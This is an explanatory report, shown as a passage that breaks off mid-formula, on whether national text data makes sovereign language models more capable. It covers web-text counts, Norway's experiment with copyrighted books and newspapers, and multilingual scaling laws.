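# Does national data make sovereign language models more capable?

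## The claim about national data and how to test it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. Once trained, it can answer questions, translate, summarise documents and write code. Companies in the United States and China make most of the well-known models, but since about 2023 many other governments have backed their own. A sovereign model is a language model built mainly by domestic institutions, usually with state backing, and presented as a national alternative to foreign models. Examples include Singapore's SEA-LION, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China.

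*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed policy reports, industry memos and interviews and found no universally accepted definition of a sovereign language model. It concluded that most people who use the term mean a model that a country's own institutions make from local data, with local infrastructure and expertise, to reflect the country's language and culture.

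Much of the case for sovereign language models rests on national data, meaning text in a country's languages or about its society. Some of this text is on the public web, and the country's institutions hold the rest. The argument is that foreign developers lack this text, so a model trained on it should be better than theirs. But "better" can mean several things, and evidence that a model is better in one sense is often not evidence that it is better in another.

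### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

The best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, whose chips most developers use to train language models. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, Huang told officials that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". According to NVIDIA's account of the talk, when asked what the leader of a developing country should do, Huang replied that the first step would be to put the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model, and that this was not very costly or hard. TweakTown also quotes Huang as saying at the event that a country must take its data and "refine that data". Markovitz and Akram (2026) report in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on how AI is becoming the next great infrastructure build* that Huang similarly advised countries at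 Davos in January 2026 to exploit their "fundamental natural resource, which is your language and culture".

NVIDIA sells chips to governments that take this advice, and Circuit, in *Jensen Huang* (2024), called the Dubai talk a strong sales pitch. The claim could still be right despite this commercial interest, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, especially as neither remark specifies what a model would be better at.

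David Lam, a former visiting fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, makes a more careful case in Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. Lam calls local data "a clear geographic advantage" and wants Southeast Asian developers to make acquiring it central to their strategy. Lam's example is ILMU, a Malaysian model whose developer employs a large team to gather educational, government and other Malaysian material under domestic licences. But Lam also says such models don't have to beat the major ones in every respect, only serve local needs that the major ones serve badly. Similarly, a paper by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that an overwhelming number of developers in the region had no wish to rival OpenAI or Google.

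*Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of national AI programmes written with Ukraine in mind, makes the most direct claim about results. Its summary states that national models outperform global ones on localised benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and names Brazil and Albania. The evidence in the survey is weaker than that claim. For Brazil, it reports that Sabiá-2, a Portuguese-language model from the startup Maritaca AI, beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most tests and roughly matched the newer, stronger GPT-4 on others. Its Albanian examples are a government virtual assistant and a tender for a model to translate European Union law, neither of which is a test result. It also cites BgGPT, which in some cases did better than ChatGPT and Meta's Llama on Bulgarian school exams, "especially" against models of its own size.

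Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University challenge the claim most directly. They call the belief that sovereign models serve their own populations best an "untested claim". They tested ten models and found, among other things, that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered questions about Korea and Thailand more accurately than the Korean and Thai models did. Others doubt the projects because of money and scale, and their objections could all be right even if national data improved models considerably. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, expects economies of scale to keep frontier development in the hands of a few. The Guardian's *Governments are spending billions on their own 'sovereign' AI technologies* (2025) lists high costs and shortages of computing power and talent. TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for 'AI sovereignty' are 'doomed,' analyst says* reports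 a forecast that most countries' attempts will fail.

### What goes into a language model

A model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most models have billions of them. A developer who starts from scratch gives them random values. A program called a tokenizer then splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model tries to predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. This stage, called pretraining, is where a model learns grammar, facts and most of its general skill, and where national data mostly enters. PhoGPT, a Vietnamese model released in 2023, has 3.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 102 billion tokens of Vietnamese text, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

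Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Instruction tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of requests and good responses, which teaches the model to do what users ask. PhoGPT's developers tuned their model on a set of instructions with responses and nearly 300,000 conversations. *Typhoon-S* (2026) describes the same step for ThaiLLM-8B, a Thai-focused base model that did not follow instructions until the researchers tuned it. Most people use only the tuned model, and its test scores reflect both stages of training, so a developer with excellent local text can still get a poor result if the tuning is done badly.

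Few national teams train a model from scratch. They can instead adapt an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. They may only instruction-tune it, or they may first train it further on text in the national language, which is called continued pretraining. Lam calls building on an open model the cost-effective approach, and SEA-LION now does this with data from 13 regional languages. The Carnegie Endowment found that Southeast Asian developers mostly adapt existing models because pretraining from scratch requires so much data and computation.

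The amount of computation follows a simple rule of thumb. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, then the training compute *C*, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For PhoGPT the formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10⁹) × (1.02 × 10¹¹), or about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip, would need about 26 days.

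The formula does not depend on the content of the tokens, so training on a token of Thai case law takes as much compute as training on a token of English gossip. National data can change what a model learns from each operation, and it can add to *D* when other text runs short, but it does not provide the computing power needed to perform the operations.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

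If a newspaper reports that a national model "beats" foreign ones, the claim could rest on any of three comparisons, each testing something different.

The cleanest test trains the same model with and without the local text and keeps everything else the same, so that any difference in scores is due to the text. If the researcher adds local text to the original training data, the total amount of data, *D*, increases. The model then gets more compute as well as different data, and part of the gain may come from the extra training. If the researcher instead replaces an equal number of other tokens, compute stays fixed, and the result shows whether local text raises scores more than the text it replaced. Comparing a model before and after continued pretraining is a test of the first kind, since it adds data. Outsiders can seldom run either test on a sovereign model trained from scratch because,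 as Chae and colleagues point out, most developers of sovereign models do not disclose their training data, not even its size or mix of languages.

A second kind of report compares a national model with a foreign one of the same size. *Typhoon-S* compares the researchers' tuned version of ThaiLLM-8B with Qwen3-8B, a 119-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba ("8B" means eight billion parameters). The Thai model did clearly better on tests of native Thai usage and local knowledge. The researchers suspected that several benchmarks translated into Thai favoured Qwen, which could use skills it had learned mostly from English.

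That result matters to anyone choosing between two small models, but it is weaker evidence of why the Thai model won, since the two differ in much besides their Thai text. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, reports a small, similar experiment on French and treats the outcome only as "trend evidence" because the local and global models differed in architecture, training data and objectives. Models of equal size can also differ in compute, since by the formula a model trained on ten times as many tokens as another with the same *N* has had ten times the compute.

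Lastly, a report may compare a national model with the best model available from anyone. Most users care about this comparison, but it is the worst at isolating the effect of data, because size, compute, tuning and engineering skill all vary at once. A national model that loses to one with a hundred times its compute may still be far better than it would have been without the local text. Beating a model with that much more compute would be impressive, provided the opponent was the best model at the time.

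Each of these comparisons can test two sorts of skill. General ability shows in any language, in areas such as mathematics, coding and academic subjects. Local ability is knowledge of a particular country and command of its language, including translation into it. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and split the gap between their performance in English and in local languages into a part due to proficiency and a part due to knowledge. English was consistently ahead on proficiency, while the local language was ahead almost everywhere on local knowledge. A single average score hides the local language's advantage, which is a good reason to score general and local ability separately. However, the study compares languages within each model, not models with and without national data, so it doesn't settle what such data adds.

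Crossing the comparisons with the two abilities gives six questions:

| Comparison | General ability | Local ability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, with and without local text | Does local text improve mathematics, coding and academic subjects? | Does local text improve knowledge of the country and command of its language? |
| National model against a foreign model of equal size | Does the national team get as much general skill out of a model of that size? | Is the national model the better small model for local tasks? |
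| National model against the best model available | Is the national model at the frontier? | Is the national model the best there is for local tasks? |

"More useful at home" is a claim about the right-hand column. For someone who can use any model, it is true only if the national model is the best available for local tasks. A hospital that has to run its model on a few of its own machines can reasonably look for the best small model, so the national model only has to beat others of the same size. In either case, crediting national data also requires evidence that local text improved local ability in the same model, since the better result may otherwise just reflect good engineering.

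The claim that national data makes a country "able to reach the frontier" has to be tested on general ability, in the left-hand column. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. For national data to get a country there, local text would have to improve its model's general ability by enough to make up for whatever the country lacks in compute. The equal-size question on general ability is also of some use to a forecaster, because a national team that matches its rivals there has shown that it trains models about as efficiently as they do, and may mainly lack compute. No local result is evidence about the frontier by itself, since a model could outscore every competitor on Thai history and be no closer to the best models in mathematics.

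A lead from national data lasts only if rivals cannot get the data. Huang's comparison of data with a natural resource is weakest on this point, because anyone can copy a public web page, whereas a country can keep its oil in the ground. A lasting lead could come from restricted data, meaning national data that foreign developers cannot obtain, such as closed archives and unlicensed books. ILMU's licensed Malaysian material may be of this kind, at least for as long as the licensors refuse to sell it to anyone else. In other projects, foreign companies are involved from the start. Bondarenko and colleagues describe the Vaani project, in which the Indian Institute of Science worked with Google to collect language data across 773 Indian districts. Gordon reported in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (September 2026) that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment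 Fund, had launched an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

### Reasons that do not depend on a better model

Governments have other motives for building models, and these would remain even if the results were poor in all six cells. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Brookings, 2026) lists national security, resilience, economic competitiveness, and cultural and linguistic inclusion. Only cultural and linguistic inclusion has much to do with what a model learns from national text. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) points out that the leading providers are often foreign companies under other legal jurisdictions and norms. Privacy is also often cited. BgGPT's backers, for example, stress that it stores and processes data inside Bulgaria.

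In June 2026, the United States government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models on national security grounds. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported proposals in India for a fund of $5 billion a year, along with calls to adopt open-source models instead. Washington lifted the restrictions after about three weeks (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The episode strengthened the case for having a model that nobody abroad can switch off, but it had no bearing on whether Indian text makes a model more capable.

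Someone who builds a model for control can accept a weaker one, within limits. Pak-Sun Ting, founder of the Hong Kong company Votee AI, told Gordon that governments do not need the most powerful models, and that Votee had trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000. Control also does not always require building a model from scratch. A ministry that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own servers keeps its documents in the country, and the developer cannot take back the copy it has downloaded. But the ministry cannot count on the next version, because the terms may change. Lam says this is why ILMU offers Malaysia the most sovereignty, despite its higher cost.

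## How much national text exists and who else can use it

National data gives a country an advantage only if there is enough of it to matter and foreign developers lack it. Researchers can fairly easily measure the amount of text on the open web, which anyone can collect with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages. Newspapers, books and broadcasts whose owners sell access are harder to count. Researchers know least about closed holdings, such as health records, unpublished court files and the copies that publishers must by law deposit with a national library.

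### Text on the open web

Most public collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has saved copies of the web for over a decade and gives them away. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) took 7.2 petabytes of archives from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, extracted the text, identified its language, and removed duplicates and poor pages. This left about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, with slightly over half the tokens in English. The table compares their counts for ten languages with those for FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), two collections published by the company Hugging Face. All the counts use the same tokenizer.

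| Language | HPLT 3.0, tokens | FineWeb and FineWeb-2, tokens | HPLT 3.0 amount relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion | 17 trillion | 100% |
| Spanish | 658 billion | 329 billion | 4.1% |
| French | 584 billion | 292 billion | 3.7% |
| Czech | 126 billion | 67 billion | 0.8% |
| Ukrainian | 81 billion | 49 billion | 0.5% |
| Finnish | 73 billion | 48 billion | 0.5% |
| Norwegian | 52 billion | 53 billion | 0.3% |
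| Catalan | 22 billion | 12 billion | 0.1% |
| Basque | 3.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.02% |
| Galician | 3.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 0.02% |

The amount of usable text found depends partly on how thoroughly people search for it. HPLT 3.0 has twice as much French and Spanish text as FineWeb-2, but its Norwegian portion is no larger, which may mean that further crawling finds little new Norwegian text.

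For languages outside Europe, *FineWeb2* (2025) gives counts in words. Russian has 589 billion, Mandarin 544 billion, Japanese 331 billion and German 262 billion. Korean has 49 billion, Arabic 33 billion, Thai 25 billion, Hebrew 8.5 billion, Malay 5.6 billion and Icelandic 1.7 billion. The number of speakers is a poor guide to any of this. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and 11 billion words, while Bokmål, the main written form of Norwegian, has 32 billion words in a country of under six million people. Nor are these filtered collections an upper limit, since the Emirati model Jais 2 trained on 624 billion Arabic tokens. (Words and tokens are not interchangeable. FineWeb-2 has about 1.3 tokens per word in Spanish and 2.4 in Finnish.)

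The text in the smallest languages also comes from a narrow range of sources. FineWeb-2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Language labels can be wrong too. Native or fluent speakers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 for Oepen and colleagues found that the Bosnian portion was mostly Serbian and that between a fifth and a third of the Asturian portion was in another language, often Spanish. A government whose language has such narrow or mislabeled data has a better case for collecting its own text than France or Spain does.

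Developers of sovereign models use the same text collections as everyone else. *EngGPT2* (2026), whose subtitle presents the model as "sovereign", describes using German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from FineWeb-2, under a licence that also lets others use it commercially. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a public Swiss model, had so much text in the 20 largest languages, including German, French and Italian, that they kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents. Spain's *ALIA 40b* used text in 35 European languages and 92 programming languages, which means much of its training data was not national.

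### How far the amount of text explains strength in a language

In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had small language models play games against themselves in different languages. For example, two copies of one model might play tic-tac-toe, one reading the rules in German and the other in English. The model, the rules and the legal moves were the same on both sides, so a consistent advantage had to come from the language. The study covered three open-weight models of three to four billion parameters (Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3), eight languages and six games, including Nim, a simplified poker and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with more than half a million matches in total.

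A language's score was its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games and averaged over all opponents and games. English was strongest on average, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest. Because the developers do not publish their training data, the researchers compared these scores with the logarithm of each language's word count in FineWeb-2, using a separate estimate for English. The correlation averaged 0.79 across the three models, which, when squared, means the amount of web text accounts for roughly 60% of the differences between languages. This estimate is loose because each correlation rests on only eight languages and English has far more text than the other seven.

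Malay was an exception. It beat Hebrew in all three models with a third less text. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Malay benefits from what models learn from English and other languages in the Latin alphabet, while Hebrew cannot. Chinese was another exception. It has about a twentieth as much text as English by this measure, yet Qwen and Ministral played almost as well in Chinese as in English. Gemma did not, although its developer had access to the same web text. Performance therefore depends a good deal on what developers do with the text they can get.

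Some of the weak play came from models failing to use skills they had in another language. German was Gemma's worst language for tic-tac-toe, despite the 262 billion German words in FineWeb-2. Having the model reason in English while the game stayed in German closed 89% of the gap with its play in English. Qwen and Ministral had learned the winning strategy for Nim but mentioned and used it far less often in Arabic and Hebrew. Reasoning in a stronger language helped much less in the poker game, and larger models may be more consistent across languages than these.

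### What national programmes have collected

Latam-GPT, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates, is a large attempt to gather text from institutions as well as from the web. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (November 2025) described a corpus of more than 8 terabytes from over 30 institutions, including court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. The network later grew to about 60 institutions in 15 countries, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026), and to more than 75 institutions, with data from 20 countries, according to the developers' description of the finished model, LatamGPT. Euronews (2026) puts the model's funding at $550,000, mainly from the Development Bank of Latin America.

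Much less than the full 8 terabytes seems to have been used in training. The developers continued pretraining Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 297 billion tokens. FineWeb-2 stores 329 billion Spanish tokens in 1.32 terabytes, so 297 billion would take up about 1.2 terabytes. The rest was probably removed in cleaning or was never plain text, since a scanned page takes up far more space than the words on it.

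Even 297 billion tokens is less than half of the Spanish text in HPLT 3.0, before counting any Portuguese. The project's supporters point out that Spanish makes up only about 4% of the data used to train large models, and Portuguese about 2%, but 4% of a ten-trillion-token corpus is 400 billion tokens, more than the whole Latam-GPT corpus. If the regional corpus helps, it will be because of what it contains. CENIA's executive director, Rodrigo Durán, told WINK News that a proportion of the data "did not exist on the Internet" and had not gone into earlier models. The size of that proportion matters a great deal, but it can't be worked out from the total, particularly as the team also used synthetic data (text generated by a model) for under-represented areas. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, by vgaraujov, reports that CENIA released the weights on June 1, 2026, without any benchmark scores.

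Malaysia's ILMU relies more on licensed text. Its team combines licensed Malaysian material with public data and text from partnerships with local institutions, and fills gaps with synthetic data under human guidance, according to *ILMU*, a w.media interview with one of the people behind the model. Fulcrum reports that all of the training data stays on infrastructure inside Malaysia. FineWeb-2 contains only 5.6 billion Malay words, so a licensed archive of even a few billion words would be a large addition.

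Even a determined effort to collect text may yield little extra for smaller languages. The Basque research centre HiTZ trained the model described in *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8* on a Basque corpus of 4.2 billion tokens. HPLT 3.0, a dataset covering almost 200 languages, has 3.2 billion Basque tokens, and some of the difference may come from how the two teams counted.

### Training with and without copyrighted Norwegian text

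Norway has run the most direct test of whether restricted data improves a model. Publishers there must deposit their work with the National Library, which has scanned nearly every Norwegian-language book and about 85% of all newspapers published in the country. In late 2023 rights-holders' organisations asked the government for compensation if developers used their works to train language models. The Ministry of Culture and Equality told the library to measure what the works contributed to the models. The library then ran an experiment with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes it. Where the library's copies were poor or missing, the team made agreements with the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted.

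The researchers built two datasets. The base dataset had 40.1 billion words of web pages, computer code, government documents, and books and newspapers that were free to use. The extended dataset had 82.1 billion words, including 18.1 billion from copyrighted books and 9.1 billion from copyrighted newspapers. Those 27 billion copyrighted words are a lot for Norwegian, since FineWeb-2 has about 32.5 billion words across the language's two written forms. But the copyrighted text comes to roughly 44 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the English text in HPLT 3.0.

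The other 15 billion extra words were not restricted. The team added foreign text and code along with the Norwegian text to keep the languages in the same proportions. Any advantage of the extended dataset is therefore only partly due to the copyrighted works.

The team trained four models of seven billion parameters, using the design of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Two started from random weights, one on each dataset. The other two started from Mistral 7B's weights, which its developer had trained mainly on English. Each model processed about 270 billion tokens, or roughly 1.1 × 10²² operations by the formula for training compute. This took about three passes through the base dataset or two through the extended one. With equal compute, the extended models trained on new text where the base models trained on repeats, though repeated text loses little of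 its value over so few passes.

The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks, nearly all of them in Norwegian, and grouped the results into nine skills, each worth up to 100 points. They also tested each model again after a short round of instruction tuning. The table shows the summed scores.

| Model | Base dataset | Extended dataset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
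| From random weights, instruction-tuned | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
| From Mistral 7B | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| From Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

The extended dataset clearly helped a model trained from scratch. It made almost no difference to a model that started from Mistral 7B, and the researchers did not test whether the small gap was due to chance. Starting from Mistral's weights raised the base score by 16%, more than twice what the extended dataset added. Mistral 7B with no further training scored 448.0, higher than the from-scratch model trained on nearly every book in Norwegian.

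De la Rosa and colleagues give two possible reasons for the small effect on the Mistral-based models. The models may have already trained on so much text that a little more of any kind made little difference, in which case restricted text would do little for any strong base model. Or Mistral's undisclosed training data may have already included similar material, in which case the text is valuable but was less exclusive than Norway assumed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers regret not using a starting model with documented training data.

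The from-scratch models improved mostly at handling Norwegian text. The score for command of Norwegian (comma rules, grammar correction and idioms) rose from 38.3 to 47.6, and summarisation rose from 32.5 to 41.0. World knowledge rose only from 41.1 to 43.4, and translation fell slightly. Among the models built on Mistral 7B, the one with the extended dataset scored lower on world knowledge, at 51.5 against 53.3. None of the tasks tested mathematics or coding, so the results provide little evidence about general ability.

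To find out which works helped, the researchers trained the from-scratch base model for another 10,000 steps on one type of copyrighted text at a time. The changes here are calculated from their total scores.

| Added text | Words | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.4% |
| Books by Norwegian authors and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.5% |
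| All books and newspapers | 26.1 billion | +5.2% |
| Books by Norwegian authors | 13.4 billion | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 billion | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 billion | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.4% |

Newspapers alone did nearly as well as any mixture, raising the score for command of Norwegian by 52% and for translation by 27%. Fiction made the model's own writing more varied but lowered its total score, and the researchers say that judging fiction fairly will require new Norwegian tests of skills such as creative writing. These nine models had about 16% more training than the base model, which may explain part of the gains. The ranking of text types is more reliable because all nine had the same number of extra steps, but this meant repeating the small fiction and translation sets about five times and the newspapers about three.

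A more recent test in English points the same way as the from-scratch result. *Stacked from One* (2026), a paper about helping models handle long documents, also compares models trained with and without Books3, a large set of copyrighted books that its hosts took offline after infringement complaints. The models trained without Books3 had higher perplexity, meaning they predicted text less well, and the paper attributes this to the books' careful structure and low noise. However, perplexity is a narrower measure than the Norwegian tasks, and one of the test sets consisted of old books, which a model trained on books would be expected to predict well.

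### Who else can get the data

Foreign developers can already use much of what national institutions have gathered, because the institutions publish it. The European Union paid for HPLT, and its makers offer the data on the most permissive terms they can. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2024), describes a major effort by the National Library of Spain to digitise its texts and make them available. *Common Corpus* (2025) lists out-of-copyright books and newspapers that any developer may train on, including about 204 billion tokens in French and 76 billion in German, but only 0.7 billion in Czech and 0.5 billion in Danish. In Brazil, legal and legislative documents are in the public domain, and they make up 24% of the 20-billion-token corpus used for *Manacá-1B* (2026). Latam-GPT's developers say they will put their corpus on Hugging Face, which would let foreign companies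 such as Meta train on its court decisions and textbooks.

Foreign companies also join these projects, as Google did with India's Vaani. TeleSemana reported that Microsoft agreed in October 2026 to give CENIA $250,000 in cloud computing credits and take part in joint research on Latam-GPT. The agreement does not specify the licence under which others may use or modify the model. NVIDIA's engineers helped ILMU's developer train a 30-billion-parameter model on local datasets, but the data stayed on the Malaysian company's cloud. A foreign partner can help with computing without receiving the text, and a government that wants to keep the text can write that condition into the contract.

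Copyright has been a weak barrier. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of 200 books the researchers could recover from 14 models, some of which had certainly trained on Books3. They recovered 32% of *Things Fall Apart*, the best-known novel by the Nigerian writer Chinua Achebe, from Llama 3.1 70B, which Latam-GPT is built on, and 14% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. A famous book can therefore end up in an American or Chinese model without its country having any say. This does not mean that foreign models have absorbed whole national literatures, because Achebe wrote in English and the recovery rate for most of the other books shown was far lower.

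A newspaper group that licenses its archive to a national project has a strong incentive to sell it to a richer foreign laboratory as well, unless the project pays it not to or the law forbids the sale. Norway's newspapers, which helped the from-scratch models most, are text that owners can sell to both.

Legal deposit offers firmer protection, but it also restricts the country's own developers. The Norwegian team could use the library's copyrighted holdings because the law permits research on language technology and the rights-holders agreed. The team will not release the models trained on those holdings. After seeing the results, some rights-holders also demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering part of the base dataset. The team had to remove about a billion words of newspaper text and train replacement models before it could publish any models. The replacements performed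 about as well.

Health records and unpublished administrative files are the hardest data for a foreign laboratory to obtain, but also the least suitable for training a public model. If researchers can recover a third of a novel from a model's weights, a ministry that trains an open-weight model on patient files risks publishing some of them. The ministry could keep the model inside the health service, where it might be very useful, but then few people outside would benefit from the data.

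## How training in one language helps another

Mistral 7B's head start in the Norwegian experiment probably came from skills it had learned mainly from English. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, the gain (or loss) in one language from training on another. Transfer lets a country with little text of its own benefit from languages that have plenty. It also lets foreign developers manage without much of that country's text.

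Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public study of the effect, *ATLAS*. It covers 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, tested in 48 languages. The training text came from MADLAD-400, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl web pages in more than 400 languages. The study's main result is a scaling law, a formula that is fitted to many training runs and predicts a model's error from its size and training data.

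### The standard law

Researchers measure a model's error as its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. To find the test loss, they use text that the model did not train on. Most work on scaling starts from the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and which takes its name from one of their models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

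As in the compute formula, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the minimum error, because nobody can predict every next word in a text. A/N^α is the error added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in the language, and B/D^β is the error added by training on too little text. These last two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, but more and more slowly.

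Longpre and colleagues fitted a law of this form to each of several languages. For English they got

loss = 0.67 + e^6.18/N^0.41 + e^8.25/D^0.41

With an exponent of 0.41, doubling the text reduces the loss due to limited text by about a quarter, whether the starting point is a billion tokens or a hundred billion. The exponent for Hindi is nearly the same, at 0.39, but MADLAD-400 has only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, compared with 2.8 trillion of English. A Hindi model of two billion parameters that trains once on all the Hindi text is limited mainly by the amount of text. Under the Hindi formula, limited text adds about 0.42 to its loss and limited size adds about 0.10. An English model of the same size that trains once on all the English text is limited more by its size, which adds about 0.07, than by text, which adds about 0.03. The English figures are an extrapolation, because the study's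 runs were much shorter.

### Counting text in other languages

The standard law has only one *D*, which is a problem for a model trained on many languages. If *D* is all the text, a Finnish token counts as much towards Hindi as a Hindi token does. If *D* is only the Hindi text, everything else counts for nothing. Longpre and colleagues replaced *D* with effective data, which gives each kind of text its own weight:

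effective data = S(target) + τ₁S(language 1) + τ₂S(language 2) + τ₃S(language 3) + τ_other S(all other text)

The target is the language in which the researchers test the model. Each τ (tau) is a fitted weight for how much a token in another language is worth compared with a token in the target language. Three languages get their own weights, and the rest share one. The law fitted best when those three were the languages that appeared most in the training mixes alongside the target. Close relatives of the target are the more obvious choice, and *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a shorter account for Google's research site, gives Spanish, Portuguese and Italian as examples for Catalan.

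Suppose a Catalan model trains on 20 billion tokens of Catalan, 100 billion of Spanish and 500 billion in other languages. If a Spanish token were worth a fifth of a Catalan one and any other token a hundredth (invented weights, to show the arithmetic), the model would have the equivalent of 20 + 20 + 5 = 45 billion Catalan tokens, more than double the Catalan text alone.

S is a saturation function, which reduces the value of repeated text. If *U* is the number of unique tokens available in a language and *D* the number the model trains on, then

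S = D, if D is no more than U

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ], if D is more than U

The constant λ (lambda) sets how fast repeated text loses its value. If λ were 0.2, a second pass through the 7.9 billion Hindi tokens would be worth about 91% of the first. Four passes, or 31.6 billion tokens, would count as 25.7 billion, and twenty passes, or 158 billion tokens, would count as only 46.5 billion. The most the text could count as, with any amount of repetition, is U × (1 + 1/λ), where U is the number of unique tokens. Here that limit is 47.4 billion tokens.

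This function is a simpler version of one from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which found that training on the same text several times helps, with diminishing returns. But the formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and found that beyond some point the test loss gets worse because the models overfit, meaning they learn the particular training text at the expense of new text. Each extra pass then does more harm than the one before, and larger models start to overfit sooner. With 250 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the standard law predicted that a model of 280 million parameters trained for 12 passes would do best, but a model of 700 million parameters trained for five passes predicted text better. Strong regularisation, a setting that penalises large parameter values,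 removed about 70% of the overfitting effect. A country with a small body of text can therefore reuse it a few times, but beyond that it needs new text or help from other languages.

### How well the law predicts

To test the law, Longpre and colleagues kept some of their runs out of the fitting and checked how well it predicted the loss in those runs. R² measures the share of variation in loss that a law accounts for, so 1 is a perfect prediction. For models trained on a single language, the standard law already scored 0.94. The table shows the scores for multilingual training.

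| Law | R² on randomly chosen runs | R² on new language mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard law | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Earlier law that groups languages by family | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target-language text only | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, target-language text and all other text | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with three languages weighted separately | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Nearly all of the gain in prediction accuracy on randomly chosen runs comes from counting foreign text at all. Knowing which foreign languages a model was trained on helps mainly with language mixes that were not included in the fitting. A developer who leaves foreign text out of the calculation will badly misjudge how well a multilingual model will perform in any one language.

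Choosing a training mix is a harder test of the law, and ATLAS did poorly in the one independent trial. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens in ten languages, using different methods to set each language's share. The mix based on ATLAS gave English, German and Spanish less than 2% each and Japanese 28%. Its summed loss across the ten languages was 25.35, worse than 24.44 for equal shares and 24.11 for the team's own method. The models were small and the researchers were promoting a rival law, but because ATLAS did worse than equal shares, it is not yet a good guide for a national team deciding which foreign text to add.

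### Which languages help which

The weights τ come out of a fit to many mixes at once. For a direct measure, Longpre and colleagues compared two models of two billion parameters. One trained only on the target language, and the other trained half on the target language and half on another. They took the loss that the monolingual model reached after 42 billion tokens and counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss. The bilingual transfer score is

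score = (2 × monolingual tokens − bilingual tokens) / monolingual tokens

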